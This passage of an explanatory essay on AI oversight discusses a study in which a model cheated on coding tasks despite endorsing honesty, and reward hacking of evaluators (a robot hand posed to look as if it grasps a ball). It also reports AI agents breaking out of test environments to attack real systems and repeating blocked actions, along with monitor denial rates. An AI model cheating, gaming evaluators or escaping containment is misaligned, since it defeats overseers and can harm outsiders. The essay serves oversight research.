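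An agent's answers to general questions about what it would do are weaker evidence than an explanation of a particular choice. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of 120 coding tasks that had no honest solution. Across five models and three levels of pressure, how often a model endorsed shortcuts was only weakly related to how often it cheated.

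Explanations seem most useful as hypotheses to test. If the disk agent says it chose A because the inventory lists the backup there, the overseer knows which entry to change in a rerun. None of these experiments tested agents with a motive to mislead, and an overseer who suspects such a motive has little reason to expect even the modest average gains.

### Reading an evaluator's feedback through their beliefs

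The same kind of modelling can also be applied to the overseer. Developers often train AI systems on ratings from human evaluators, who may be wrong about what the system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked as if it was holding the ball, so they approved. A system trained on this approval learns to put the hand there instead of grasping the ball.

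Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose crediting the approval to what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, then the rating is evidence that they value holding the ball. Their theory describes behaviour by its features. Each feature *i* has a value *r(i)* to the evaluator, is present to a degree *t(i)*, and seems to the evaluator to be present to a degree *b(i)*. Then

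*true worth = Σ t(i) × r(i)*

*rating = Σ b(i) × r(i)*

The developer knows the ratings and needs a model of both *t* and *b*. They find the values *r* that fit the ratings, then use them to work out the true worth of any behaviour.

Suppose an evaluator rates three runs of the disk agent. Freeing space is worth 1 to the evaluator and losing live data is worth −10, but the developer doesn't know these values.

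| Run | What the agent did | What the evaluator believed | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Freed space | It freed space | 1 |
| 2 | Freed space and lost live data | It freed space | 1 |
| 3 | Freed space and lost live data | It freed space and lost live data | −9 |

If the developer has only runs 1 and 2 and assumes that the evaluator saw everything, they will conclude from the ratings that losing live data does no harm. A developer who models the evaluator's beliefs will conclude only that freeing space is worth 1, and that the value of live data could be anything. Lang and Forré call this remaining uncertainty the ambiguity. Formally, it consists of the differences between the accounts of true worth that fit the same ratings.

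Run 3 removes it. Because the evaluator noticed the loss, the value of live data must be −10, and the developer can correct the score for run 2 from 1 to −9. A developer who had the same three ratings but ignored the evaluator's beliefs would find runs 2 and 3 contradictory, since they differ only in what the evaluator noticed. A least-squares fit would put the value of live data at −5, half its true value.

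The evaluator therefore doesn't have to notice every problem. In the general theory, it is enough that every combination of features that can really occur can be produced by adding and subtracting the combinations the evaluator *believes* they have seen. Lang and Forré call a model with this property complete. Prior knowledge about the evaluator's values can sometimes fill a gap. If the developer had known that this evaluator minded losing live data exactly ten times as much as they valued free space, runs 1 and 2 would have been enough.

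A developer will rarely know an evaluator's exact list of features. Lang and Forré relax this requirement with what they call belief model covering. A substitute model covers the true one if, for any values the evaluator might hold, it can reproduce both the ratings and the true worth of every behaviour. Suppose the evaluator cares about "live data" as a whole, while the developer's model has separate features for customer records and order history. If the substitute correctly represents which losses the evaluator noticed, it covers the original, because it can give both features the same value. If it is also complete, the developer will infer the right values without knowing how the evaluator thinks. However, a more detailed model may need more ratings. If the evaluator only ever noticed lost customer records, the ratings would not determine the value of the order history.

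Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a capable AI model that is shown only what the evaluator saw. If the evaluator also lacks expertise, they suggest prompting the AI to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and they ran no experiments. Their theory also assumes that a behaviour's worth is a simple sum over its features.

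When a developer knows that the evaluator missed the lost database in run 2, telling the evaluator and asking for a new rating is usually better than using this method, if it is possible. The method is for cases where telling the evaluator wouldn't help, perhaps because the flaw is in code or a proof that they can't follow. In those cases, it is also hardest for anyone to check the model of what the evaluator believed.

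### Safeguards that work whatever the agent believes

An overseer who takes a snapshot before each deletion doesn't need to know whether the agent is mistaken, unlucky or malicious. Suppose the chance of losing the database is 0.63, as before, and the loss would cost $10,000, so the expected loss is $6,300. If a snapshot lets the operator restore the database for $200, the expected loss falls to $126, even though the prediction hasn't improved. A delay before deletions become final, or an account without permission to delete live data, would have a similar effect.

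These measures don't depend on the agent's beliefs, but they can fail if the overseer's beliefs are wrong. If an administrator had read the old inventory and given the agent permission to delete "folder A", the permission would have allowed the mistake it was meant to prevent. The rule has to refer to what the folder holds when the agent deletes it. The hacking exercises failed in the same way, because the evaluators wrongly thought the models were isolated from the internet. Isolation would have protected outsiders whatever the models believed, and Anthropic thinks it would have prevented the incidents.

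By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had made several changes in response. It acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, and now asks its evaluation partners to:

- run hacking exercises without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation;
- have the model try to break out of the test environment first, under close supervision and without internet access;
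- confirm that each exercise has a solution, since an agent that can't reach its target often looks for another way;
- monitor the run continuously and end it if the model goes out of scope.

Anthropic added an internal classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Its computing clusters also block all outgoing traffic by default because of a wider security effort the company began in April, before it found the incidents.

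Isolation stops every agent by blocking the connection, whereas a monitor has to judge each action and can be wrong. Anthropic tested the monitor that reviews actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, on the incidents. The monitor would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. In a few replays, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action again. A stricter set of classifiers would have stopped all three incidents almost at once, but would also have stopped the legitimate exercises.

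Isolation can fail too. Anthropic cites OpenAI's disclosure that its own models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. This is a reason to use several layers of protection, and to have people and models look for weaknesses before an exercise begins.

A safeguard can also hide what the agent would have done without it. *AgentAbstain* warns that when an error or a lack of funds prevents harm, evaluators can't credit the agent with caution. If a restriction on the disk agent's permissions stops it from deleting the database, the overseer should record the attempt and find out why it happened. Otherwise somebody may see no record of a problem and remove the restriction.

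Some actions can't be undone. Restoring a snapshot won't recall a message that the agent has sent to a customer, or remove a harmful package that strangers have installed. The overseer can delay such actions and require a person to approve them, but that person still has to predict what each action will do.
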